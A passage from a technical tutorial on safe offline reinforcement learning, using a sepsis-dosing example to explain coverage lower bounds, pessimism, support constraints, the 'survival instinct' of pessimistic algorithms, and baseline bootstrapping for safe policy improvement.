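$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 patients without harm, the reference policy's harm rate could still be about 0.1%. A learned policy with a density ratio of up to 100 could then harm 10% of patients, five times the 2% limit in the dosing example. Lowering this bound to 2% would take 15,000 patients without harm. One harmed patient among the 3,000 would raise the bound on the reference policy's harm rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

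The trials must be independent, and each must be a whole stay if the bound is meant to cover harm during a stay. A data set of 3,000 four-hour intervals may come from 150 patients with 20 intervals each. If none of the patients was harmed, the bound is 2% per patient. Patients on one ward also share doctors and equipment, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients.

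A history without harm provides the least evidence of safety for actions that the reference seldom takes. If doctors gave a particular dose to only three of the 3,000 patients and all three did well, that dose's rate of harm could still be as high as 63%, because the other 2,997 patients received other doses.

### A careful reference avoids the evidence

Wei and colleagues argue that all-policy coverage is impossible to meet in safe offline learning, because it would require data from every dangerous state and action. The definition of the coefficient shows how severe the conflict is. If the reference produced the records, then for any non-negative cost

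$$J_c(\pi)\;\le\;C^\pi J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the reference has an expected cost of 0.01 and some possible policy has an expected cost of 1. Then that policy's coefficient is at least 100, and so is the all-policy coefficient. Halving the reference's expected cost doubles this minimum. If the reference never causes harm but some possible policy can, the all-policy coefficient is infinite, no matter how many records there are.

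A large coefficient doesn't prove that a policy is dangerous, since the policy may choose a better treatment that the doctors never tried. But finding out exposes patients to possible harm. In the dosing example, estimating dose C's 40% rate of serious harm to within about 5.5 percentage points requires giving it to 300 patients, about 120 of whom would be seriously harmed.

### Covered features, missing states

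With 47 measurements per patient, hardly any two patients are in exactly the same state, so algorithms can't use a table of states. They instead choose from a class of candidate value functions, each of which predicts the return from every state and action. A class is correct if it contains the true function. In ordinary prediction from labelled examples, a correct linear class and examples that vary in every feature are enough for accurate predictions. *A Tutorial* (2025), a guide to the theory of offline learning, explains that they are not enough for long sequences of decisions, because the algorithm never observes true values and has to fit its estimates to other estimates.

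Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, study the case where every policy's value function is linear in $d$ known features and the records are spread as evenly over those features as possible. They show that even then, estimating a policy's value over $H$ steps can take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records.

Their construction has $k=d/2$ ordinary states at each step and one special state that never appears in the records. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by $\sqrt k$. Because values are linear in the features, its value is $\sqrt k$ times an ordinary state's value. One of the two actions in each ordinary state leads to the special state at the next step, so values grow by a factor of $\sqrt k$ with every step back from the end. A mean reward of $r_0$ in the ordinary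 states at the last step gives the special state at the start a value of $r_0k^{H/2}$.

With $d=20$ and $H=10$, the problem has 110 states, and the records miss only ten of them. The policy's value is 0 in a world where $r_0$ is zero and 1 in a world where $r_0$ is 0.00001. The two worlds' records differ only at the last step, where the reward is a coin flip with a bias of one in 100,000, and detecting that bias takes roughly ten billion records. If we relabel the reward as a cost, the algorithm can't distinguish a harmless policy from a harmful one.

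The policy that produced the records is an exception, since averaging its recorded outcomes gives its value directly. For other policies, Wang and colleagues describe two conditions that restore a guarantee. The first is that the features the policy meets at each step stay close to those in the records. They must be very close because the error bound multiplies one factor per step, and a factor of 1.5 at each of 20 steps multiplies to about 3,300. The second condition is completeness. If any function in the class is used to value the next state and the immediate reward is added, the result must also be in the class, so that the algorithm can represent every target it has to fit.

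### Covered states, too many of them

*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves that even full coverage of states would not solve the problem. In its construction, the all-policy coefficient is at most 16, and the class has only two functions, one of which is correct for every policy. The number of records needed still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, and the number of states can be arbitrarily large.

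Leaving out discounting, the problem is like a doctor's choice between two treatments. The first has a known recovery rate of 37.5%. The second puts the patient into one of a vast number of conditions, from which the recovery rate is unknown. The records cover all conditions evenly, including many that neither treatment can produce. The conditions that neither treatment can produce sometimes lead to an outcome Z, whose value isn't in the records.

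| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conditions that the second treatment can produce | 50% | 25% |
| Recovery from one of those conditions | 25% | 50% |
| Outcome Z from any other condition | 75% | 50% |
| Recorded conditions followed by recovery | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Recorded conditions followed by Z | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Recorded conditions followed by failure | 50% | 50% |
| Better treatment | First | Second |

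The totals are identical in the two worlds. Only repeated records of the same condition would help show which conditions lead to recovery and which to Z, and repeats are rare when there are so many conditions. The value functions don't help either, because Foster and colleagues set the value of Z so that all conditions in a given world have the same value. The trouble comes from the irrelevant records, which cover conditions that the second treatment can't produce. Without them, the algorithm could count recoveries. Foster and colleagues call the presence of these records over-coverage.

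Records from a real reference contain only states that some policy can reach, which rules out this exact construction. Foster and colleagues therefore build a layered version in which policies produce all the data. The number of records must then grow with the number of states, or exponentially with the coefficient or the length of the problem. Jia and colleagues show that even with complete trajectories from one behaviour policy and a coefficient that grows only as $H^3$, estimating another policy's value can take a number of trajectories exponential in $H$.

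Their explanation is that the algorithm has to lump together states that every candidate function values equally, even if those states lead to different places. In their example, the policy has left a certain group of states by the third step. In the lumped model, however, it appears to stay there with a probability of at least 86% per step when $H=20$, while the group's share of the records roughly halves with every step. The records cover the policy well in the real problem but very poorly in the lumped model, and it is the lumped model that determines how many records the algorithm needs.

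Several further assumptions rule out such cases. One is completeness, but in the two-treatment example it would require a separate function for every possible set of reachable conditions. Another is that a second class of functions contains the true ratio of visits to records. A third, pushforward coverage, requires the records to include every state that can follow any state and action, in proportion to how likely it is to follow. A careful reference will usually not meet this requirement, because it avoids the states that follow dangerous actions. In a deterministic environment, all-policy coverage and a correct class are enough.

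Complete trajectories can also help. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, assume all-policy coverage and that every policy's value function is linear in known features, whereas Jia and colleagues assume a correct class only for the policy under evaluation. Their method skips states where the choice of action hardly matters and adds up the rewards along the way, which requires unbroken trajectories. The number of trajectories it needs grows as $C^4H^7d^4/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. This expression is about $10^{17}$ for $C=10$, $H=20$, $d=10$ and $\epsilon=1$, which is too many trajectories to collect in practice. Tkachuk and colleagues also leave open whether the computation can be done efficiently.

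These are worst cases, and harm may be much easier to estimate from real sepsis records. But the constructions show that a flexible model and a good coverage score are not enough to make an estimate of harm trustworthy.

### Covering only the best policy

A careful reference can't cover every policy, so it is more realistic to hope that its records cover the best one. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that this isn't enough, even if the class is both correct and complete.

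In their example, the first decision is between two actions with average rewards of 0.5 and $0.5+\Delta$. Each leads through one of many intermediate states to a final choice among three actions, only one of which appears in the records. After the better first action, the recorded final action gives a reward of 1. After the worse one, it gives 0, while one of the two unrecorded actions gives 1 and the other gives −2. A sensible algorithm won't risk the −2, so it has to choose the better first action. The value functions don't help it do this, because they assume the best final action and so give every intermediate state a value of 1.

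With $\Delta=0.01$, the algorithm needs on the order of 10,000 records to distinguish the two first actions by their rewards. It could also distinguish them if the same intermediate state appeared in records of both the first step and the second, but this is unlikely when there are many such states. Until one of these happens, the algorithm can only guess, which loses about 0.5 on average even though the first rewards differ by only 0.01. Liu and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can have an almost exact value function and still be unable to determine which policy is safe to use.

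A large gap between the best action and the next best restores the guarantee, as does a comparable condition for continuous actions or a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The example suggests why the penalty helps. If the reference never takes the two unrecorded actions, the KL penalty for taking them is infinite. The intermediate states then have value 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and a correct class has to reflect that difference. With such a penalty, Liu and colleagues need a number of records that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. However, their error bound worsens as the penalty weakens, and for small penalties, halving the weight roughly quadruples the bound. The bound also applies to return minus the penalty, so it doesn't limit harm.

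Cost limits make the coverage requirement even harder to meet. A common type of algorithm raises the penalty on harm when its current policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit. Ko and colleagues point out that this requires an accurate cost estimate for every policy the algorithm passes through, including policies that the records barely cover. Their own method uses ratios of how often a policy visits each state-action pair to how often the pair appears in the records. It needs coverage of only one optimal policy, together with function classes that contain that policy's ratio and the values of all policies. It also needs a known upper bound on the optimal policy's coefficient, which can't be determined from the records alone. With about $1/\epsilon^2$ records, the resulting policy has close to the best return but may exceed the cost limit by a small margin.

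## Avoiding actions the data do not show

An offline algorithm can keep the learned policy away from actions missing from a careful reference's records, even though it can't supply the missing data. One way is pessimism, which gives a low value to whatever the records leave uncertain. A stricter way is to forbid any action that the reference never takes. This makes the learned policy safe if the reference never causes harm and a few other conditions hold, but it gives no guarantee if the reference causes harm in even one stay in a million.

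### Penalties and prohibitions

Jin, Yang and Wang proposed a simple form of pessimism called PEVI in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020). The algorithm starts at the last decision and works backwards. For each state and action, it averages the recorded rewards, adds the estimated value of the states that followed, and subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of records of that state and action. A state-action pair with no records gets the lowest possible value. In each state, the algorithm then picks the action with the highest value.

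Suppose the records in the three-dose example come from 1,000 patients, 900 on dose A and 100 on dose B. By Hoeffding's inequality, a recovery rate measured on $n$ patients is within $1.36/\sqrt n$ of the true rate with probability at least 95%. Subtracting that margin lowers A from 70% to 65.5% and B from 75% to 61.4%. C has no records, so it gets zero. The learned policy therefore gives everyone A, and serious harm falls to 1%.

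With 100,000 patients, the margins are ten times smaller. A now scores 69.5% and B 73.6%, so the learned policy gives everyone B, which again breaks the limit on harm. The penalty reflects only uncertainty about recovery, so here more data make the learned policy more dangerous.

The penalty does protect the return. If every estimate is within its margin of the truth, the chosen action is worse than the best one by at most twice the best action's margin. The records therefore need to cover only the best action well, which is why pessimism can work with single-policy coverage.

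A support constraint is the prohibition. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) defines it as giving zero probability to every action that has zero probability under the behaviour policy. It describes a method by Xiao and colleagues that does this. If the reference produced the records, the learned policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}e^{A(s,a)/\alpha} & \text{if }\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

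where $A$ is the advantage and a smaller $\alpha$ favours the best action more strongly. The reference's probabilities decide which actions are allowed and have no further influence. A KL penalty would also multiply each weight by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and the true recovery rates, the support constraint gives B to 73% of patients and causes serious harm to 4.7%. A KL penalty of the same strength gives B to 23% and causes serious harm to 2.2%.

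Designers accept the looseness of a support constraint because the reference policy may be mediocre. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a policy that must match the behaviour policy's probabilities can remain poor even when the data contain the best action. A support constraint lets the learned policy take that action every time.

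A support constraint applies only to the current action, while PEVI passes the low value of unrecorded states back to earlier decisions. PEVI therefore also avoids a common action that often leads to unrecorded states. However, a large enough estimated reward can outweigh a weak penalty in PEVI, whereas a support constraint rules out unrecorded actions regardless of their estimated reward.

### A reference that never causes harm

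Safety carries over exactly under three conditions.

1. The state includes everything that affects the probabilities of the next state, and the reference chooses its actions from that state alone.
2. The reference never reaches a harmful state.
3. The learned policy treats the same kinds of patients and takes only actions to which the reference gives positive probability in the current state.

Under these conditions the learned policy never reaches a harmful state either. To prove it, suppose that it could. Then some trajectory $\tau$ would pass through a harmful state with $p_\pi(\tau)>0$. That probability is a product, so each of its factors would have to be positive. The factors for admission, $d_0$, and physiology, $T$, are the same under both policies. By the third condition, wherever $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is positive, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ is positive too. Therefore

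$$p_\pi(\tau)>0\;\Longrightarrow\;p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)>0$$

and the reference could also reach the harmful state, which contradicts the second condition. (This version of the proof assumes that states and actions are discrete.)

The proof doesn't require knowing $T$, and it doesn't limit the density ratio. The learned policy can always take an action that the reference takes once in a million decisions. It can also combine parts of different recorded stays into a course of treatment that no patient received.

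Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) prove in *DexDICE* that if costs are never negative and the reference policy has zero expected cost, any policy that visits only the state-action pairs the reference visits also has zero cost. This is because every pair the reference visits must have zero cost. The data can come from several policies, provided each has zero expected cost.

The argument fails if the reference policy has any risk, because the support constraint only distinguishes between zero and non-zero probabilities. Suppose the doctors give a fatal combination of drugs in one stay in a million. The combination is in the support, so the constraint allows the learned policy to give it to everyone. The probability of harm can then rise from one in a million to certainty. A cap on the density ratio would limit that rise. Seo and colleagues point out that if the safe policy gives every action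 some probability in every state, the constraint excludes nothing.

Records alone can't show which case applies, because even a long clean history never proves that the risk is zero.

### Paying the same cost twice

Cumulative cost causes a different failure, even when the reference policy meets its limit in every stay. Suppose a drug speeds recovery but strains the kidneys. Each dose has a cost of 1, and the limit is 1 per stay. For each patient, the doctors toss a coin to decide whether to give one dose on day one or on day two.

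| | Day one | Day two | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, heads | Drug | No drug | 1 |
| Reference, tails | No drug | Drug | 1 |
| Learned policy | Drug | Drug | 2 |

The recorded state includes only the day. Half the patients received the drug on each day, so giving it is within the support of the data on both days. An algorithm that maximises recovery gives the drug on both days, which is twice the safety limit.

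The learned policy's concentrability coefficient is only 2, so poor coverage is not the cause, and more records would not change the result. The earlier bound, $J_c(\pi)\le C^\pi J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, allows a cost of exactly 2. If the doctors instead gave one dose on a randomly chosen day out of 20, the learned policy could give 20 doses.

The first condition of the theorem fails here because the doctors remember the coin toss, which the recorded state omits. Designers can fix this by adding to the state whether the patient has already had the drug. No patient who had it on day one received it again on day two, so the constraint then forbids the second dose. More generally, designers can add the running total of cost to the state and count any total above the limit as harmful. The theorem then applies, as long as the reference never exceeds the limit in any stay. However, the same records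 then have to cover more states.

Adding the running total to the state is no remedy if the reference policy meets the limit only on average. Suppose the doctors decide each day's dose by a separate coin toss. The expected cost is still 1, but a quarter of patients get two doses. The records include those patients' stays, so the learned policy may still give everyone two doses.

### The survival instinct

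Pessimism can keep a policy to actions that appear in the data even when the reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies with standard offline algorithms after replacing the true reward with zero, random numbers or its negative. Many of the policies still did well under the true reward.

Li and colleagues explain this by showing that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it had an extra constraint. It approximately maximises whatever reward $\tilde r$ is in the data, subject to never leaving the data's support:

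$$\max_\pi\;J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{(s,a):\,\mu(s,a)=0}d^\pi(s,a)=0$$

They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. Their theorem assumes that some policy can stay within the support, that the records cover the best policy, and that breaking the constraint slightly gains only a little reward. If $t_{\text{exit}}$ is the first step at which the learned policy enters a state outside the support, their safety guarantee is equivalent to

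$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,t_{\text{exit}}}\big]\le\iota$$

where $\iota$ shrinks as the records accumulate and the pessimism strengthens. The discounting makes this weak over long runs. With $\gamma=0.99$, leaving the support at step 500 counts as only 0.0066, so a bound of 0.01 would allow every run to leave at that step.

A good return needs one more assumption, which Li and colleagues call positive data bias. It holds when every policy that stays in the support and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward is also nearly optimal on the true one. Ordinary data collection can produce this bias. For example, if a robot's run ends when it falls, the longest runs tend to be the best. In a small grid world, Li and colleagues ended every run that touched lava. PEVI treated short runs as having the lowest return and reached the goal with all three wrong rewards. A policy that copied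 the records failed because familiar actions could still lead to places where the records stopped.

The larger experiments involved about 16,000 trained policies. One algorithm, ATAC, which chooses the policy that does best under a pessimistic estimate of its value, had these scores on simulated robots, on a scale where an expert scores about 100:

| Records | Average in the records | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
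|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, mixed policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The hopper is a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. In the medium-skill records, it stayed up for an average of 457 of 1,000 steps. ATAC trained on the negated reward kept it up for 998.

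These scores are better than a designer with only wrong rewards could expect, because Li and colleagues used the true score to tune the strength of the pessimism separately for each data set and reward. They also deleted the falls from the records when they trained on wrong rewards. Otherwise the data would have included fallen states, and a policy could have stayed within the support by falling. Hospital records that include deaths have the same problem. Deleting the falls doesn't explain ATAC's success, because ATAC scored only 88.1 on the medium-skill hopper when it was trained on the true reward with the falls deleted.

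Deleting the falls matters much more for CQL, a popular algorithm that lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions. With the true reward on medium-skill records of a two-legged walker, CQL scored 81.4 when trained on all the records but only 2.1 when the falls were removed. With a zero reward, it scored 2.0. The survival instinct therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

The last two rows of the table show how wider coverage can hurt. The mixed hopper records come from many policies, so a learned policy can stay within them in many ways, and training on a wrong reward can lead to a bad one. PSPI, another pessimistic algorithm, kept the hopper upright for all 1,000 steps with the negated reward but scored only 31.0. The hopper probably barely moved, since the true reward counts forward movement as well as staying upright. The half-cheetah's runs all last 1,000 steps however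 well the robot runs, so staying within the data is weak evidence of good running. With wrong rewards, ATAC scored below the average of the records it learned from.

A broad dataset makes costs and returns easier to estimate, but it also lets a pessimistic algorithm choose from more policies. Li and colleagues conclude that a narrower set of good records can be better when the reward is unreliable.

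### Safe states that lead to harm

Li and colleagues also claim that if the data contain only safe states and some policy can stay among them, a pessimistic algorithm should learn a policy that visits only safe states with high probability. The policies that collected the data needn't be safe, because designers can delete the records of unsafe states afterwards.

They tested this on 16 simulated navigation tasks by deleting every transition with a cost. ATAC met the cost limit on nine tasks and PSPI on six. The best specialised algorithm for each task, which used all the records, met it on seven. These results are respectable for such a simple method, but the policies were far from visiting only safe states. Even the safest policy averaged about 17 units of cost per run, against a limit of about 34, although the filtered records contained no cost.

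Deletion can leave behind states that are safe for the moment but have no safe way out. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that an operator stops just before a collision. The final recorded state is safe, but without the operator, momentum would have carried the robot into the obstacle. A hospital ward that transfers patients shortly before they collapse would leave similar records. The theorem about support doesn't cover these cases, because it requires the reference policy itself to be safe. A policy that needs an operator's help to stay safe, or that looks safe only because someone deleted its failures, doesn't meet that requirement.

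Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from 17 tasks and set a stricter limit of 10 units per run, which none of Li and colleagues' policies would have met. Policies that simply copied the remaining data exceeded the limit on all 17 tasks, averaging 4.4 times the limit. FISOR, which is designed to avoid states with no safe way out, also failed on all 17 because it had no examples of harm to help it identify those states. CCAC, which relies on conservative value estimates, met the limit on three tasks, but its average was the highest, at 12.6 times the limit.

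Xue and colleagues address this by adding knowledge from outside the records. A language model turns a written description of the danger into a cost function, which they check against 100 unsafe examples. A learned model of the environment then simulates how safe states could lead to harm. With these additions, FISOR met the limit on 15 of the 17 tasks, though its average normalised reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

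### When the support is only an estimate

Even if the reference policy is perfectly safe, a finite set of records contains only part of its support. Any recorded action is in the support, but taking it may lead to an unrecorded state, especially if the reference policy seldom took that action. In that state, the algorithm has no recorded action to choose from, although it could copy the reference policy if the designers still have it.

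Almost every new patient's state is unrecorded, so the algorithm has to generalise from similar ones. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* does this with a penalty. It assumes that the behaviour policy's trajectories stay inside a safe set and adds a KL penalty for departing from that policy. The behaviour policy can be a hand-built controller or a model fitted to safe records. To keep the penalty finite, the method first mixes the behaviour policy with a small amount of uniform choice:

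$$\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)+\frac{\eta}{|\mathcal A|},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)\propto\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $Q$ is the estimated value and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The paper argues that the mixing doesn't affect safety, because only the original behaviour policy collects data. That is true during training, but the final policy gives every action a positive probability, so the support theorem no longer applies. In the sepsis problem, with 25 actions and $\eta=0.01$, an action that doctors never take starts with a probability of 0.0004. If the algorithm overrates it by $7.8\lambda$ compared with the other actions, the learned policy takes it half the time.

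The paper tests the method on two small problems. In FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid with holes, the learned policy reached the goal more often than the behaviour policy. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole for 500 steps, and the paper counts any angle beyond 9° as unsafe. Among policies with the maximum return, the learned policy had the smallest average peak angle. An average doesn't show how often the pole passed 9°, so the test doesn't establish that the policy stayed in the safe set. When the actions were continuous and the behaviour policy was fitted to records, the learned policy became overly cautious and performed poorly, which the paper attributes to errors in the fitted policy.

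DexDICE, the method of Seo and colleagues, estimates the support directly. It learns from a few safe demonstrations, a few high-performing ones and a large unlabelled set. A classifier scores how typical each state-action pair is of the safe demonstrations, and the method rejects any pair that scores below the 1st percentile of the safe demonstrations' own scores. Seo and colleagues prove that a policy confined to the accepted pairs never enters the unsafe region, with high probability over the data. The proof requires the classifier's error to be small at every state and action, which no finite test can confirm.

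The trained policy isn't confined to those pairs anyway, because it draws actions from a normal distribution, which gives positive density to every action. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only an ideal policy. The classifier also made errors, scoring between 0.64 and 0.95 on 11 tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such errors can push the policy's cost over the limit. On one task where a robot moves in a circle, DexDICE's cost was 0.27 times the limit with this classifier, and between 2.8 and 4.8 times the limit with four less accurate ways of estimating the support.

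DexDICE met the cost limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks. A variant that penalised departures from the safe demonstrations' distribution met it on 32 but had lower average returns in all three groups of tasks. In these tests, the support constraint improved returns more than it improved safety. The "safe" demonstrations could have costs up to the limit, so the zero-cost theorem would not have applied even with a perfect classifier.

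On a real wheeled robot, DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle. Ten trials without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of up to 26% per trial, at 95% confidence. Seo and colleagues also tried moving each proposed action back into the estimated support before the policy took it. This greatly reduced unsupported actions but could not eliminate them, because a policy that has already left the data may be in a state where no action is supported.

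## Changing the reference only where the data suffice

If the designers still have the reference policy, the learned policy can fall back on it wherever the records run short. It copies the reference there and changes only the choices that the records cover well. Algorithms of this kind aim at safe policy improvement, which is a statistical promise about return:

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_{\text{ref}})-\zeta\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

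As before, $\zeta$ is the tolerated loss, and $\delta$ caps the probability that an unlucky sample of records leads to a larger loss. If 100 hospitals each trained a policy on their own records with $\delta=0.05$, about five of them could get a policy that falls short of the reference by more than $\zeta$. An algorithm that always returns the reference unchanged never violates this guarantee, so methods should also be judged by how much they can improve on the reference with a realistic number of records.

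### Testing a candidate on old records

The designers can train a candidate policy by any method and then test it on records that played no part in the training. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the test is a lower confidence bound on the return of a policy that has never run. It relies on importance sampling, which multiplies the return $R(\tau_i)$ of each of the $n$ recorded trajectories by its density ratio:

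$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i)$$

Trajectories get more weight if the candidate would produce them more often than the reference would, which makes the average correct in expectation. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same three researchers, turns the bound into a training procedure. The user chooses a minimum return and a $\delta$, and the probability that the procedure outputs a policy whose return is below that minimum is at most $\delta$. If the minimum is the reference's return and no candidate passes the test, the user keeps the reference.

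In the three-dose example, the candidate policy that gives everyone dose B has a density ratio of 10 for patients who received B and zero for all others. If 100 of 1,000 patients received B and 75 of those recovered, the estimate is $10\times75/1{,}000=75\%$, which is exactly right. But the standard error is 8.3 percentage points, so the lower 95% limit is about 61%. That is below the reference's 70.5%, so the test rejects the candidate even though it is better. The dataset would need about 9,300 patients for the candidate to pass even half the time, assuming the error is normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each weighted outcome lies between 0 and 10, raises that number to about 74,000.

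Long stays are much harder to evaluate with importance sampling. If a candidate policy always takes an action that the reference takes half the time, only about one recorded stay in a million matches the candidate for 20 intervals. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Guo and co-authors that the data these methods need grow exponentially with the number of steps. However, importance sampling requires no model of the environment and no list of states.

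Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee because each round has its own chance of accepting a bad policy. The original paper put the total chance over $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$. Thomas corrected this to $k\delta$ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (2017). With $\delta=0.05$, the bound reaches 50% after ten rounds.

### Planning for the worst plausible environment

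Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow took a different route in 2016. They estimate the transition probabilities from the records and then consider every environment close enough to the estimate to be plausible. For an action with $N(s,a)$ records, the plausible probabilities of the next state differ from the estimated ones by at most

$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}}$$

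where the difference is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states, and $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The true environment is in this set with probability at least $1-\delta$. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the best guaranteed advantage over the reference:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{M\text{ plausible}}\big[J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

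Both policies should be compared in the same environment $M$. Suppose either 60% or 80% of patients survive the first night, regardless of treatment, and nobody knows which. The reference cures 75% of the survivors and a new policy would cure 80%. Of all patients, the reference therefore cures 45% or 60%, and the new policy would cure 48% or 64%. Comparing the new policy's worst result (48%) with the reference's best (60%) would lead us to reject the new policy, although it does better by three percentage points in the first case and four in the second.

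Petrik and co-authors proved that this optimisation is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast exact method, and proposed an approximation. Laroche and colleagues object that the approximation assumes no error in the transition probabilities under the reference, and report that its safety check always failed in their experiments. A simpler robust method maximises the worst-case return without comparing it with the reference. In a small grid world, the resulting policy stayed in the middle, where the records were most plentiful, instead of heading for the goal.

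The same 2016 paper also proves a simpler result: if every state-action pair has enough records, the policy that is best in the estimated environment meets the safety guarantee without worst-case planning. This theorem does not apply if even one pair has too few records, and a careful reference policy leaves many such pairs.

### Counting visits and copying the reference

Laroche and colleagues' baseline bootstrapping does not require the data to cover every state-action pair. The algorithm counts how often each action was recorded in each state and compares the count with a threshold, $N_\wedge$. If the count is below the threshold, the learned policy must take that action with the same probability as the reference. The remaining probability in that state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold. The algorithm then re-estimates the values under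 the new policy and repeats the update until nothing changes. It needs the reference's action probabilities, or an estimate of them.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate one update in a state with four actions. They also propose a relaxed version, which may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it.

| Action | Estimated value | Records | Reference | Strict version | Relaxed version |
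|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Too few | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | Enough | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | Enough | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | Too few | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Action 4 has the highest estimated value, but neither version takes it more often than the reference does, because the estimate is based on too few records. The estimated value of the state rises from 2.6 under the reference to 3.0 under the strict version and 3.2 under the relaxed one.

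For the strict version, Laroche and colleagues prove that the promise holds with

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\big[\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and the bracket is the improvement that the estimated environment predicts. A larger predicted improvement leaves more room for error.

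A few records aren't enough to estimate what a rare action does, so the proof avoids estimating rare actions one by one. It treats a well-recorded action, together with any rare actions that follow before the next well-recorded one, as a single extended action. The learned policy takes rare actions exactly as often as the reference did. So if the reference collected the data, each record of a well-recorded action is also a fair sample of the extended action it begins. This limits the error in the estimated return of any policy that obeys the constraint. The reference obeys it too, so the bound counts the error twice, once for the learned policy and once for the reference.

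The theorem concerns return only. In the three-dose example with 1,000 patients and a threshold of 20, doses A and B are both well recorded, so the algorithm moves everyone to B. It keeps the promise but, as before, exceeds the limit on harm. (Later extensions handle several objectives at once, which can include a cost.)

### Millions of visits in theory, a handful in practice

Consider a problem with 25 states and 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and returns scaled to at most 1. The designers want a margin of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05. The theorem that requires every pair to be well recorded then demands

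$$N=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\delta}=320{,}000\times25.6\approx8.2\text{ million}$$

visits to each pair. There are 100 pairs, so the records would have to contain at least 820 million decisions, spread perfectly evenly.

Bootstrapping needs enough visits only for the pairs where the policy may change, but its theorem sets a higher threshold. If the estimated environment predicts no improvement, the threshold rises from about 8.2 million visits to about 32.8 million. If it predicts an improvement of 0.2, about 3.6 million visits are enough. Laroche and colleagues suspect they could halve the error term, which would lower the 32.8 million to 8.2 million, but they haven't proved it.

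Their experiments used thresholds between about 5 and 20. Galesloot and colleagues used 3 on three of their test problems and 7 on the fourth. For the problem above, a threshold of 20 gives an error term of 128, although no return exceeds 1. The guarantee therefore gives no useful bound at these settings, and the support for bootstrapping with low thresholds comes from experiments.

### What happened in 100,000 repetitions

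The main test was a five-by-five grid world, the same size as the worked example. The agent moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips sideways or backwards. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, discounted by the time it takes. The reference policy has a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times. Each time, they drew new records, trained a policy with every algorithm and calculated each policy's true performance. They reported the mean and the average of the worst 1% of runs, which shows how designers fare when their records are unlucky.

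Ordinary offline learning, which simply optimises in the estimated environment, beat the reference on average but produced catastrophic policies fairly often, sometimes even with very large data sets. The reference takes some actions so rarely that they appear only once or twice among many records. In the estimated environment, an action recorded once always has the outcome it had that time, so if the agent happened to slip towards the goal, the slip becomes a reliable shortcut.

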